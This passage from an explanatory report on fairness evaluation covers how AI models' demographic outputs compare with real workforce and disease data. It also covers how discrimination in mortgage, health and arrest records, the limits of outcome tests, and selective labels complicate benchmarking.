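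The odds that a character was female were 2.31 times the base model's after the first stage of further training, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. If women made up half of the base model's characters in an occupation, multiplying the odds by 3.14 would raise their share to 76%. A share of 5% would rise to only 14%.

The final model's carpenters and mechanics were therefore still mostly men. In terms of the earlier regression, later training mainly added a shift towards women and left the stereotypes in place. Many hiring audits also find a preference for women. The base model's share of women was already higher than the 2025 BLS figure in nearly all of the 84 occupations the researchers considered, so later training widened an existing gap.

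The steady rise from stage to stage is less certain than the overall increase. The 95% confidence intervals after the first stage (1.72 to 3.11) and the last (2.14 to 4.62) overlap considerably. The base model also needed a differently worded prompt because it can't follow instructions, which may account for some of the increase between the base model and the first stage.

Nobody has explained the shift. Gadhia and colleagues searched the example answers used in the first stage and found 7.7% more female words than male ones. But most mentions of the 15 occupations in those answers referred to men, so simple counts would not predict such a large move towards women.

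### Which population is the benchmark?

So far the benchmark has been the American workforce, but *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) used both US and global labour data. Each of 13 image generators received one prompt for each of 75 jobs, of which 25 were stereotypically male, 25 stereotypically female and 25 neutral. Men appeared in 93% of the images for stereotypically male jobs, 68% for neutral jobs and 22.5% for stereotypically female jobs.

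For the male jobs, the images showed 11.9 percentage points more men than the US data but only 8.5 points more than the global data. The gaps differ because men hold a larger share of these jobs worldwide (84.5%) than in the United States (81.1%). For the female jobs, the images showed slightly fewer men than either benchmark, but the gaps were small enough to be due to chance.

Contreras also scores each generator by comparing how far its images and the real workforce are from an even gender split. If men hold 81% of the jobs in male-dominated occupations and appear in 88% of the images, the distances from 50% are 31 and 38 points, so the generator exaggerates the imbalance by about 22%. The final score is the average for male-dominated and female-dominated occupations. Imagen 4 Fast scored +0.6% against US data and −2.0% against global data, so whether it counts as amplifying or reducing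 stereotypes depends on the benchmark.

That reversal is too small to mean much, since with at most 25 images per category, one different image would change the score by about six points. Averaging also hides larger differences than the choice of country produces. Imagen 4 Fast's +0.6% combines a 22% exaggeration in male jobs with a 21% reduction in female jobs. Gen-4 looks balanced overall, with men in 46.7% of its images, but it had the highest exaggeration score because it showed men in 96% of the images for male jobs and 4% for female jobs.

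Contreras got the labour figures by having four language models look them up and taking the median of their answers. Contreras's company, Aymara, sells the software that ran the test.

The choice of occupational category can matter far more than the choice of country. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 images of 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. One prompt asked for a "cleaner", a word that covers two BLS categories with very different workforces. The researchers used a weighted average of the two categories, which was 46% women. In the images, between 8% and 20% of the cleaners were women, depending on the version.

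| Benchmark for "cleaner" | Women in the workforce | Shortfall of women in the images |
|---|---|---|
| Janitors and building cleaners | 29% | 9 to 21 points |
| Both categories merged | 46% | 26 to 38 points |
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 89% | 69 to 81 points |

The images show too few women by every benchmark, but the size of the error depends heavily on which benchmark is used. The choice of benchmark also matters for "scientist". Gupta and Brown use a figure of 48% women for a broad group that includes physicists (about 20% women) and psychologists (about 75%). The images of scientists showed 1% to 18% women, and the top of that range is only slightly below the figure for physicists.

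Their finding for social workers doesn't depend on such a choice. Women hold 82% of those jobs but made up only 22% of the social workers drawn by Stable Diffusion 2.1. Newer versions were not steadily better, since men appeared in 77% of the images from the oldest version, 81% from the third and 70% from the newest.

### Ranking groups by disease

The case for matching real figures is clearer in medicine, where a false belief about who gets a disease could mislead a diagnosis. In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) tested whether models associate each disease with the groups of Americans it affects most. They measured the probability a model assigned to sentences like "asthma patients are usually white in America", swapped in other groups, and ranked the groups by probability. They did this for 89 diseases, but only 15 had comparable official prevalence rates.

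Kendall's tau compares a model's ranking of groups with the real one by checking the order of every pair. It is 1 if the model puts all the pairs in the right order, −1 if it reverses them all and 0 if it gets as many right as wrong. The highest score among the widely used open models was 0.32 and the median was −0.07. Llama-2-70B ranked Black people first for all 89 diseases in Spanish and white people first for all 89 in Chinese, so its top choices in those languages can't come from medical knowledge.

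The test may still understate what the models learned, because its sentences describe each group's share of patients, while the official figures give the rate within each group. Suppose a disease affects 5% of white Americans and 10% of a group that makes up 1% of the population. "Patients are usually white" would be true, even though the smaller group has twice the rate. A model that perfectly reflected these facts would score poorly. The probability a model gives a sentence also depends on how common its words are, regardless of what the model has learned about disease.

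Researchers could ask a model for the rates directly, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They tested only open models from 2024 or earlier, so their results are mainly of historical interest.

### Real shares, equal shares or neither

Researchers agree that models should give accurate disease rates, but they disagree about how often a model should make the developer a woman when someone asks for a story about a software developer. About 21% of American software developers are women.

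Matching real demographic shares makes the most sense when the invented people represent a population. A company testing an app for nurses on fictional users, for example, needs roughly the mix of people who will use it. Matching also avoids hiding inequality. If half the developers in generated text were women, a reader could easily conclude that the profession was already equal. But current shares may partly reflect past exclusion, and a model that matches them repeats that pattern to everyone who uses it.

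Supporters of equal shares can reply that a story shows one person, so it can't match a profession that is 21% female, and that people don't read bedtime stories for employment statistics. Van der Linden and colleagues cite research suggesting that people are less likely to consider a profession attainable if they don't see themselves in it. On this view, a model that writes for millions of children should not show four male developers for every female one just because that is the ratio today.

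Equal shares are awkward with more than two groups, because someone has to decide which groups to count. *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (Jiang, Keleg and colleagues, 2026) uses an "even" target for race with five groups, which would make a fifth of the workers in every American occupation Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander. An even mix can also be absurd in a historical setting, as when Google's image generator depicted Nazi soldiers as people of colour.

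The third position is that neither set of shares should be a general target. Van der Linden and colleagues treat the BLS figures as a description of the workforce, and Gadhia and colleagues call them a reference point that models don't have to match. The best argument for this view is that the same model serves people with different needs, so a deviation from any one target doesn't show harm.

In the occupations where van der Linden and colleagues could compare salaries, the median pay gap in the official data was $7,592 in men's favour, while three of the four models typically gave men and women identical salaries. Measured against the official data, that is an error, but few people would want to correct it by giving fictional women lower salaries. Van der Linden and colleagues would rather make such choices explicit and adjustable. But many users will ask only for "a developer", and the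 model still has to generate a specific person.

Jiang and colleagues tried to train small models towards both targets. Their method makes a model choose a hidden marker for "male" or "female" before it answers. If T is the target share of women and P is the probability of the female marker, training tries to minimize

T × log(T ÷ P) + (1 − T) × log((1 − T) ÷ (1 − P))

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only when P equals T. A second part of the training teaches the model to write text that agrees with the marker.

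The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's average distance from the target share of women, in percentage points, across 14 US occupations. The researchers trained a separate version of the model for each target and type of task. The short answers are replies to questions such as "What is the gender of the nurse?"

| Target | Short answers, before | Short answers, after | Stories, before | Stories, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
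| Real shares | 13 | 9 | 26 | 26 |
| Equal shares | 31 | 6 | 38 | 38 |

The training worked for short answers but had no visible effect on stories. The other three models also showed little or no improvement in stories, and some moved further from the real shares. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model's existing associations are harder to override in longer texts. Simply stating the target in the prompt moved Qwen2.5-7B's short answers further from it, to a distance of 23 points for real shares and 41 for equal ones. So a developer who has chosen a target may still be unable to reach it in the texts that people read.

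Some results are bad whether the target is the real share of women or an equal one. Before training, one of the small models described 8% of its software developers as women, which is below both the real 21% and an equal 50%. Gemini described 85% as women, which is above both. The choice of target matters more for chefs. The model with the lowest share of women among its chefs still described 59% as women, which is 9 points above an equal share but 36 points above the real one.

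## Do historical records themselves contain discrimination?

Some historical records do contain discrimination, though how much is hard to measure. American mortgages are the best-studied case. Recent studies with access to credit scores find that lenders denied Black applicants 2 to 3 percentage points more often than white applicants with similar finances. In Boston in 1990, the gap for Black and Hispanic applicants was about 8 points. Part of the recent gap probably reflects risks that are missing from the data. But none of these figures includes earlier discrimination, at work or in housing, that damaged applicants' finances.

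Discrimination in historical records is a problem for some benchmarks but not others. To test whether a model would treat applicants more unequally than loan officers do, a researcher needs the officers' actual decisions, including the discriminatory ones. But if the researcher treats those decisions as correct answers and scores a model by how often it agrees with them, the model can score higher by reproducing the discrimination.

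### A perfect score with a ten-point gap

In a hypothetical example, a lender reviews 1,000 loan applicants from each of two groups, A and B, and 800 people in each group deserve approval. The lender approves all 800 in group A, but in group B it approves 700 and wrongly rejects the other 100. An evaluation then compares two models with the lender's records. One model copies every past decision, and the other approves exactly the people who deserve it.

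| | Copying model | Correct model |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in group A | 80% | 80% |
| Approved in group B | 70% | 80% |
| Gap between groups | 10 points | none |
| Agreement with the records | 100% | 95% |
| Share of group A's recorded denials that the model approves | 0% | 0% |
| Share of group B's recorded denials that the model approves | 0% | 33% |

The copying model gets the better accuracy score because the correct model is counted as making an error on each of the 100 people the lender wrongly denied. A common fairness check, which compares a model's error rates between groups, would also pass the copying model and flag the correct model as favouring group B. Nobody could discover the mistake from the approvals and denials alone, since the 100 wrong denials look like all the others.

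A paired test can still detect a model that copies a lender's discriminatory decisions. To reproduce those decisions, the model must infer group membership from something in the file, such as a name or neighbourhood, so some of its decisions will change when an auditor changes the right signal. Label bias distorts the comparison with the historical record, but not the internal disparity measured by a paired test.

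*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) gives a similar example from machine learning in general. A credit-scoring model may maximize overall profit and still reject creditworthy minority applicants because its training data reflect redlining, the old practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods based on their racial make-up.

Tests of language models carry the same risk whenever they score models on agreement with past decisions. Some classifiers of consumer complaints, for example, learn to label a complaint "meritorious" if the company gave relief. Agarwal and colleagues compared models' reasons for denying mortgages with the reasons lenders had recorded. But as Bhutta and colleagues point out, a lender that discriminated illegally would be unlikely to admit it when reporting its reasons, so a model's close agreement with that lender would not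 be a good sign.

### Outcomes that miss their target

Many records contain a measurable stand-in for what people care about, such as medical costs in place of illness. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examines software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help. The software predicted each patient's medical costs and treated high costs as a sign of serious illness. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because of unequal access to care, so Black patients got lower scores than their health warranted. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of the patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. A check against cost records would have missed the problem, because the software predicted costs about equally well for both groups.

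Criminal justice records have a similar problem. Courts and parole boards use scores that predict whether a person will be arrested again, because nobody has a record of every offence. Suppose 30% of people in each of two groups reoffend, but police catch half of the reoffenders in one group and 40% in the other. The records will show reoffending rates of 15% and 12%. A score that predicts arrests perfectly will rate the first group as higher risk, although both groups reoffend at the same rate.

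Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by using only arrests for violent crime, where police have less discretion than they do over drug and traffic offences. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested whether those arrests are a neutral measure. They examined about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Each involved one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white.

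Within states, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and rape, but generally arrested white offenders at higher rates for robbery and assault. Geography accounted for most of that difference, because arrest rates were lower in places where Black people made up a larger share of violent offenders. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put fewer resources into less serious violence against Black victims, or that communities with a history of over-policing may cooperate less. They did not test either explanation directly.

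For robbery and assault, arrest records may understate offending by Black people relative to white people. Earlier research that Fogliato and colleagues cite found the opposite problem with drug and traffic offences, for which racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest. Applying the same correction to all arrest data would therefore make some of the data less accurate.

The study is limited to crimes that police knew about. When the researchers used regression to account for details such as weapons and injuries, the estimated effect of the offender's race changed direction depending on which crimes they included. They conclude that simple models of "the effect of race", including those in many earlier studies, may not capture what is going on.

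Unlike mortgage denials, arrest data can be checked against a separate source. Surveys of crime victims provide estimates of who commits violent crime, and the racial mix in those surveys roughly matches the mix in arrests.

### Applications that never reach a decision

Discrimination can also affect who appears in a record. A mortgage denial rate normally covers only applications that the lender decided, so it leaves out those that applicants withdrew. In 2024, applicants withdrew about 674,000 applications for first mortgages on homes they planned to live in, while lenders denied about 526,000, according to García and Garriga.

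Some mortgage applications lapse because applicants never finish the paperwork. In *Racial Disparities in the Mortgage Application Process*, Meehan and Park (2025) analysed more than 37 million applications from 2018 to 2024. They found that Black borrowers were 41% more likely than white borrowers to have incomplete applications, after accounting for recorded differences between applicants, loans, lenders and neighbourhoods.

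Applicants may leave an application unfinished by choice or because the lender gave them poor help. Some evidence supports the second explanation. Bhutta and colleagues used a survey of recent mortgage borrowers and found that lenders gave minority borrowers worse service. Lenders also often attributed their extra denials of minority applicants to incomplete applications or unverifiable information.

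Some prospective borrowers never get as far as applying for a mortgage. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending* (Lewis-Faupel and Tenev, 2024) cites an experiment in which lenders were less likely to answer requests for information from people whose names suggested they were Black. Bhutta and colleagues looked for signs that this happens on a large scale by comparing the number of formal applications with the number of credit checks by mortgage lenders, and found no consistent pattern. Relative to credit checks, Black borrowers were somewhat more likely than white borrowers to apply, and Hispanic borrowers somewhat less likely. However, the method relies on people who already have a mortgage, so it provides little evidence about first-time buyers.

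Complaint files have the same weakness, since a customer who doesn't know how to complain leaves no trace in them.

### How much of the mortgage gap remains after adjustment

The official 2023 mortgage denial rates were 16.6% for Black applicants and 5.8% for non-Hispanic white applicants, a raw gap of 10.8 percentage points. The CFPB warns in its *Summary of 2023 Data on Mortgage Lending* that the data omit some legitimate measures of credit risk, and says that regulators analyse additional information before reaching a conclusion about a lender.

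Lenders made the same objection more than thirty years ago, when the first records to include applicants' race showed large racial gaps. Munnell, Browne and colleagues responded in *Mortgage Lending in Boston* (1992) by asking Boston lenders for the missing details, including credit histories, debts and employment. Their request covered every Black and Hispanic applicant for a conventional mortgage in 1990 and a random sample of 3,300 white applicants.

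Minority applicants had weaker credit histories, heavier debts and smaller down payments on average, which explained much but not all of the gap. Accounting for these differences reduced the gap from 18 percentage points to just over 8 in the version of the study published in 1996, according to a summary by the Boston Fed (2020).

The size of the remaining gap depends partly on whose finances the researchers hold fixed. In the 1992 paper, minority applicants with white applicants' characteristics would have been denied 17% of the time, compared with 11% for actual white applicants, a gap of 6 points. In the published version, white applicants with minority applicants' characteristics would have been denied 20% of the time, compared with 28% for actual minority applicants, a gap of 8 points. Revisions to the study may account for some of the difference between the two gaps. But one would expect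 a larger gap among weaker applications, because more of those decisions are close.

According to the 1992 paper, lenders approved 97% of minority applicants with unblemished credentials. But fewer than 20% of borrowers had no blemish, and lenders seemed more willing to overlook flaws when the applicant was white. Bowen and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-4 Turbo, whose racial gap was widest for risky applications.

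Critics said that Munnell and colleagues had omitted relevant factors, used the wrong statistical model, relied on data with errors and ignored racial differences in foreclosures. In *Mortgage Lending in Boston? A Response to the Critics*, Browne reports that race still affected an applicant's chances of getting a mortgage after the analysis accounted for the concerns of some of the strongest critics.

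Since 2018, lenders have had to report credit scores to regulators, so researchers with access to the confidential files can repeat the Boston study for the whole country. *The Role of Race in Mortgage Application Denials*, by Ky and Lim (2022), two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, is one of these national studies. The table compares three of them with the Boston study. The gaps are percentage-point differences between Black and white applicants, except in Boston, where the minority group also includes Hispanic applicants.

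| Study | Applications | White denial rate | Raw gap | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munnell and colleagues, published version | Boston, 1990 | about 11% | 18 | just over 8 |
| Ky and Lim | Conventional purchase loans within standard limits, 2018–2020 | 3.0% | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Lewis-Faupel and Tenev | Conventional purchase loans, 2018–2019 | 5.3% | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Bhutta and colleagues | Purchase and refinancing loans, 2018–2019 | 8% | 9 | 2.0 |

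The three recent studies report fairly similar adjusted gaps but differ widely on how much of the raw gap the adjustment explains. Adjustment removed more than three quarters of the raw gap in Bhutta and colleagues' study but only a third in Ky and Lim's. The main reason is probably that Ky and Lim had already excluded applicants with credit scores below 620, very small down payments, or debt payments above half their income, so their raw gap was small to begin with. Choosing a sample this way is itself a kind of adjustment, though readers may not recognize it as one.

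The gaps also differ in relative size. Adding 2.9 points to a denial rate of 3.0% nearly doubles it, while adding 2 points to a rate of 8% increases it by a quarter.

Even with the same three risk factors, estimates of the gap can differ. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev adjusted for credit score, debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-value ratio. When they assumed that each factor has a linear effect on denials, 4.8 points of the gap remained, but only 3.2 points remained when they divided each factor into narrow bands, which allows for sudden jumps. Comparing applicants within the same lender reduced the gap to 2.7 points.

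Bhutta and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the adjusted gap since the Boston study to lenders complying better with fair-lending law. Their controls were similarly detailed, so a difference in method seems unlikely to explain a drop from 8 points to 2. But the Boston study covers a single city while theirs covers the whole country, and automated underwriting spread in between. The raw disparity has changed less. Minority applicants in Boston were 2.7 times as likely as white applicants to be refused in 1990, and the 2023 national figures for Black applicants give a ratio of 2.9.

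### Could missing risk factors explain the rest?

An adjusted gap of 2 points could still reflect ordinary risk that the records omit, such as a lack of savings. The best evidence for this comes from underwriting software that does not use race, because its recommendations also show the unexplained 1.5-point gap between Black and white applicants described earlier.

Bhutta and colleagues also tested the idea by comparing the 100 largest lenders:

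1. They measured each lender's strictness by how often it denied white applicants, compared with other lenders' treatment of similar white applicants.
2. They calculated each lender's adjusted gap between minority and white applicants.
3. They checked whether the stricter lenders had larger gaps.

Stricter lenders had larger racial gaps, with a correlation of 0.63 for Black applicants, and the least strict lenders had gaps close to zero. A strict lender might require large savings, which the records don't show. It would then turn down more applicants of both races than other lenders do, and if Black applicants have less saved on average, the increase would be larger for them, even if no one considered race. Stricter lenders' borrowers also fell behind on payments less often than other borrowers with similar recorded finances, so the extra strictness does seem to reflect real risk.

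This test is weaker evidence than the software's recommendations, because unequal treatment could produce the same pattern. If every lender were 25% more likely to deny a Black applicant than an identical white one, a lenient lender that denied 4% of white applicants would deny 5% of Black applicants, a gap of 1 percentage point. A strict lender that denied 20% of white applicants would deny 25% of Black applicants, a gap of 5 points. The strict lender would have the larger gap even though savings played no part.

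Other checks found no clear sign of prejudice by lending staff. The gap was no smaller at online lenders, where applicants have less personal contact with employees, and no larger where a few lenders dominate the market. The gap was somewhat larger in areas with more racist internet searches, but so was the unexplained gap in the software's recommendations, which suggests that unrecorded risk also differs more between groups in those areas.

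Lewis-Faupel and Tenev calculated how strong a missing factor would have to be to eliminate the gap. A factor as closely linked to race and to lenders' decisions as the credit score could explain some of the gap in interest rates, but not the gap in approvals. This is consistent with Bhutta and colleagues, who say only that missing factors explain at least part of the remainder. Together, the studies suggest that lenders' unequal treatment of otherwise similar applicants now accounts for between zero and 3 points of the denial gap nationally.

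A national average can hide differences among lenders. At least 85 of the 100 largest lenders had a positive adjusted gap for each of the three minority groups that Bhutta and colleagues examined, and at least ten had estimated gaps of 4 points or more. The national average may therefore be a poor benchmark for a lender that wants to compare a model with its own staff.

### What adjustment can hide

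Even if lenders treat similar applicants alike, adjusting for applicants' finances can hide earlier discrimination that damaged those finances. García and Garriga found that denial rates jump by 15 to 17 percentage points once an applicant's debt payments exceed 50% of income. Take someone who earns $6,000 a month and would owe $2,900 in payments, a debt-to-income ratio of 48%. If an employer had paid this person 5% less because of race, the income would be $5,700 and the ratio 51%. The lender would apply the same rule to everyone, yet this applicant's chance of denial would rise sharply. A study that adjusts for the debt-to-income ratio would attribute the extra denials to risk.

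Savings can also reflect earlier discrimination. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev found that Black applicants borrow a larger share of the home's price than white applicants with the same credit score. They suggest this may be due to the racial wealth gap. That gap partly results from the decades when, according to Ky and Lim, lenders and government policies shut Black families out of home loans.

The gap in Lewis-Faupel and Tenev's data shrinks by half a point when they compare people who applied to the same lender, which may mean that Black applicants more often end up at strict lenders. If so, every lender could be treating its own applicants fairly even though Black applicants as a group find it harder to get a loan.

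The researchers who report small adjusted gaps accept much of this. Ky and Lim say that their analysis does not address how systemic racism shaped borrowers' credit, income and wealth. Bhutta and colleagues write that the differences in risk can be traced "at least in part to discriminatory treatment elsewhere", and they limit their study to any further discrimination by lenders.

A lower income makes a loan harder to repay, whatever caused it, and a lender that ignored income might leave the borrower with a debt they can't afford. If most of the denial gap comes from applicants' finances, stricter policing of lenders won't close it. Bhutta and colleagues therefore recommend measures that would improve minority applicants' credit records, including better data on credit history.

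Much of the dispute is about which question to answer. Neither the raw gap nor the adjusted gap measures the total effect of discrimination over an applicant's life. The raw gap also includes differences with other causes, such as age or where people live, and the adjusted gap excludes earlier discrimination. To separate the effects of discrimination from those other causes, a researcher would have to follow people from school and work through to the loan application, which mortgage records don't allow.

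The same problem arises in software audits when auditors choose which factors count as "legitimate". Ferrara treats education as a relevant qualification and warns that simple fairness measures can wrongly flag a system whose results differ by gender only because education does. An employer may reasonably want educated staff, but if schools had favoured boys, a hiring system that passed an audit adjusted for education would still reproduce that favouritism.

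### How much this matters when testing a model

For mortgages, label bias as large as recent studies have found would barely change a model's accuracy score. Even if the whole 2-point gap were unjustified, only about 2 in every 100 Black applicants would have a wrong decision in the records. A model that matched lenders' decisions 90% of the time would differ from them on 10 in every 100 applicants, mostly for other reasons.

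Comparisons between gaps are much less reliable, because the gaps are only a few points wide. GPT-4 Turbo's 1.3-point gap in the test with names looked slightly smaller than the lenders' 2-point gap. But if missing risk factors explain half of the lenders' gap, only 1 point reflects unequal treatment, and the model looks slightly worse than the lenders, though its margin of error allows either conclusion.

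The age of the record can matter even more. GPT-4 Turbo's 8.5-point gap when race is stated outright is far larger than the lenders' recent 2-point gap, but almost the same as the gap Munnell and colleagues found in Boston in 1990. A vendor could use the older study to present the model as no worse than human lenders, but that would be true only of lenders more than thirty years ago.

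## Do later results, such as missed payments, show whether a gap is justified?

Later results can only partly show whether a gap is justified. If a lender says it refused more people from one group because they were riskier, repayment records may help check that claim, because they show what borrowers did rather than what a loan officer thought of them. But average repayment rates can suggest discrimination where there is none and hide it where it exists, and lenders never find out whether the people they refused would have paid. In a detailed 2025 audit of an American online lender, Black borrowers paid slightly higher interest rates than white borrowers, but the difference was too small to cover their higher default rate.

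### Why average repayment can mislead

The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test in the 1950s. If a bank's Black borrowers repay more often than its white borrowers, the bank may be approving Black applicants only when they are exceptionally likely to repay. Unlike an adjusted gap, the test doesn't require the researcher to know everything the bank knew about each applicant.

The weakness is that Becker's argument is about the bar for approval, while a repayment rate is an average over everyone approved. Suppose a bank knows each applicant's exact chance of repaying and approves anyone with a chance of at least 80%. It receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups.

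| Chance of repaying | Group A | Group B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 600 | 200 | Approve |
| 84% | 300 | 400 | Approve |
| 60% | 100 | 400 | Refuse |

Of the approved applicants, 92% in group A and 88% in group B repay. The outcome test would suggest that the bank held group A to a higher standard, although it applied the same rule to everyone. Group A's average is higher because it has more very safe borrowers. The right comparison is between the borrowers closest to the cut-off, who have an 84% chance of repaying in both groups. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) describe this failure in detail in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*.

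The same averaging can hide discrimination. If the bank, out of prejudice, refuses half of the group B applicants who have an 84% chance of repaying, the repayment rate among its remaining group B borrowers rises to 90%. That is still below group A's 92%, so the test would suggest that the bank favours group B, even though it has refused 200 people in that group who would have got loans in group A.

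### Tests that look for the cut-off

Simoiu and colleagues developed a threshold test to estimate the cut-offs directly. They designed it for police searches, where the later result is whether officers find contraband such as drugs or weapons. For each race and police department, the test estimates how the chance of carrying contraband varies among stopped drivers and how high that chance must be before officers search.

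The same search data can fit opposite conclusions about which group officers search on weaker evidence. In one of Simoiu and colleagues' examples, officers search 71% of one group and find contraband in 39% of those searches, compared with 64% and 44% for another group. Officers might be searching the first group when the chance of contraband is at least 30%, and the second only when it is at least 35%. But the same figures could also result if the second group's threshold were 25%. To choose between such explanations, the test assumes that risk follows a particular family of curves, and that race and department affect the curve separately. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, object that the results are sensitive to these assumptions.

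In their own test, Gaebler and Goel infer discrimination only if a group is approved less often and also repays more often. They prove that this conclusion is correct if one group's share of applicants rises or falls steadily with the chance of repaying. The invented bank meets this condition, since group B makes up 80% of the applicants with a 60% chance of repaying, 57% of those with an 84% chance and 25% of those with a 96% chance. The condition can fail when lenders can tell good risks from bad much more easily in one group than in the other.

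The tradeoff for this reliability is that the test is often inconclusive. It is inconclusive here because group B's approval rate and repayment rate are both lower than group A's. That is the right result when the bank applies the same rule to both groups, but the test is still inconclusive when the bank refuses half of the 84% applicants in group B out of prejudice. It would detect the prejudice only if the bank refused more than 300 of those 400 applicants.

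In practice, the test can be more informative. Gaebler and Goel applied it to 2.8 million police stops by 56 Californian agencies in 2022. It indicated that 33 of the agencies searched Black people on weaker evidence than white people. The ordinary outcome test suggested the opposite bias in about a third of the agencies.

Researchers can also study borderline cases directly. If a court or bank assigns cases to strict and lenient officials more or less at random, and records who decided each case, researchers can estimate results for people whom only the lenient officials would approve. Auditing a model that produces scores is easier, because the auditor can use the scores to identify approved borrowers who were close to the cut-off.

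### An audit of an online lender

Comparing profits is another way to avoid the problem with averages. If a lender sets each interest rate to match the borrower's risk, and competition limits what it can charge, it should expect about the same return on every loan. Average profits should then be similar across groups even if one group is riskier. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to 79,251 three-year personal loans that a large American online platform made in 2019.

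The platform used an automated underwriting model, not a language model, to approve and price loans without human involvement. Unlike most researchers, Coots and colleagues could see all the information the model used about each borrower. They did not have borrowers' recorded race or gender, so they relied on the platform's estimates. They measured profit as an annual rate of return, which accounts for the size and timing of payments.

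| Borrowers | Average annual rate charged | Default rate | Annual profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 20.2% | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| White | 19.4% | 10.7% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Hispanic | 20.3% | 12.4% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Asian | 19.1% | 10.6% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Men | 19.7% | 11.8% | 8.3% |
| Women | 19.6% | 10.5% | 9.1% |

The lender charged Black borrowers interest rates 0.8 percentage points higher than it charged white borrowers, which is worse treatment by that measure alone. But the extra interest did not make up for the extra defaults, so the lender undercharged Black borrowers when judged by profit. Women paid almost the same rates as men but defaulted less often, so the lender made more money from them.

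Coots and colleagues found little support for two other explanations of the profit gaps. The lender aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, but this should have made Black and male borrowers more profitable, not less. These borrowers might also have been better at shopping around and accepting only good offers, but similar gaps remained when the researchers used a second dataset of 125,345 applications to estimate what would happen if every approved applicant took the first offer.

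The most likely cause is poor probability calibration. The lender would not share its risk scores, so the researchers trained their own model on the same information, without race or gender. Its predicted default rates matched the actual rates for white, Asian and Hispanic borrowers, but were too low for Black borrowers. They were about right for men and slightly too high for women. The lender's own prices showed the same pattern. Among people charged the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women defaulted less often than men.

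The researchers then added race and gender to their model, which corrected its probability calibration for every group. They estimate that using this model would have these effects:

- Approval rates would fall by about 3 points for Black applicants and 0.5 points for men. They would rise by about 1 point for white, Hispanic and Asian applicants and 1.5 points for women.
- Average interest rates would rise by 0.8 points for Black borrowers and 0.3 points for men, and change little for the other groups.

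US law forbids lenders to use race or gender in this way. The extra information also barely improved the model's overall ability to predict who would default, so an overall accuracy score would not have revealed the problem.

A paired test could not have found it either, because the lender's model doesn't use race. Whether the system is fair depends on whether fairness means ignoring race or charging people according to their actual risk.

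The audit covers only one lender, and it tests prices but not approvals. A lender that refused minority applicants at random and charged the rest fairly would pass. The audit also doesn't explain the difference in default rates. Earlier discrimination may have contributed, and Coots and colleagues suggest that borrowers with the same recorded finances may differ in how much financial help they can get from friends and relatives.

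### Nobody knows whether refused applicants would have repaid

The audit's profit figures include only people who got a loan. This problem, called selective labels, becomes serious when a new model would approve different people. In their language-model audit, for example, Bowen and colleagues could check delinquency only on mortgages that lenders had already approved.

Suppose a bank approves 700 of 1,000 applicants, and 630 of them (90%) repay. A language model would also approve 700, including 600 the bank approved. Of those 600, 552 (92%) repaid. The bank refused the other 100, so nobody knows whether they would have repaid. The repayment rate for the model's 700 could be anywhere from 79%, if none of the 100 would have repaid, to 93%, if all of them would have, so the 92% doesn't show that the model chooses better than the bank. If most of the 100 belong to one group, a comparison between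 groups is even less certain.

Researchers have several ways to deal with the missing results:

| Method | Assumption about the 100 people | Model's repayment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Score only the known cases | They would repay as often as the other 600 | 92% |
| Estimate from similar borrowers | They would repay as often as approved people with the same recorded details (say 85%) | 91% |
| Calculate the full range | None | 79% to 93% |
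| Lend to a random few of them | Those few represent the rest | Depends on the results |

Scoring the model only on cases with known outcomes is simple, but it probably makes the model look better than it is, because the bank presumably had reasons for refusing the other applicants. It can also miss unfairness. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that a disparity measured only among accepted people ignores any disparity among those refused.

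Lenders often use the results of similar borrowers to estimate whether rejected applicants would have repaid, a practice called reject inference, according to *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021). One version gives more weight to borrowers who resemble applicants the bank rarely approved. If the bank approved one in five applicants with the same recorded details, each approved applicant counts as five people.

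*Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) combines such weights with predictions of the missing results. It also adjusts for differences between the people in the old records and those the model will be used on. The method assumes that no unrecorded factor affects both approval and repayment, that every type of applicant had some chance of approval, and that people with the same details would have the same results in both populations.

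These conditions are hard to meet for mortgages. A bank with a strict cut-off gives some applicants no chance of a loan. Bhutta and colleagues suspect that loan officers also see savings or other facts that the data omit. Ulichney and Coston note that nobody can directly test the assumption about unrecorded factors using the available data.

Calculating the full range avoids these assumptions, but often doesn't answer the main question. Even so, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) show in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that it is sometimes possible to find a decision rule that is more accurate for both groups, with no larger gap in approval rates, whatever the missing results are. This matters in American employment law, where a practice can be illegal if a less discriminatory one would serve the employer's purpose equally well.

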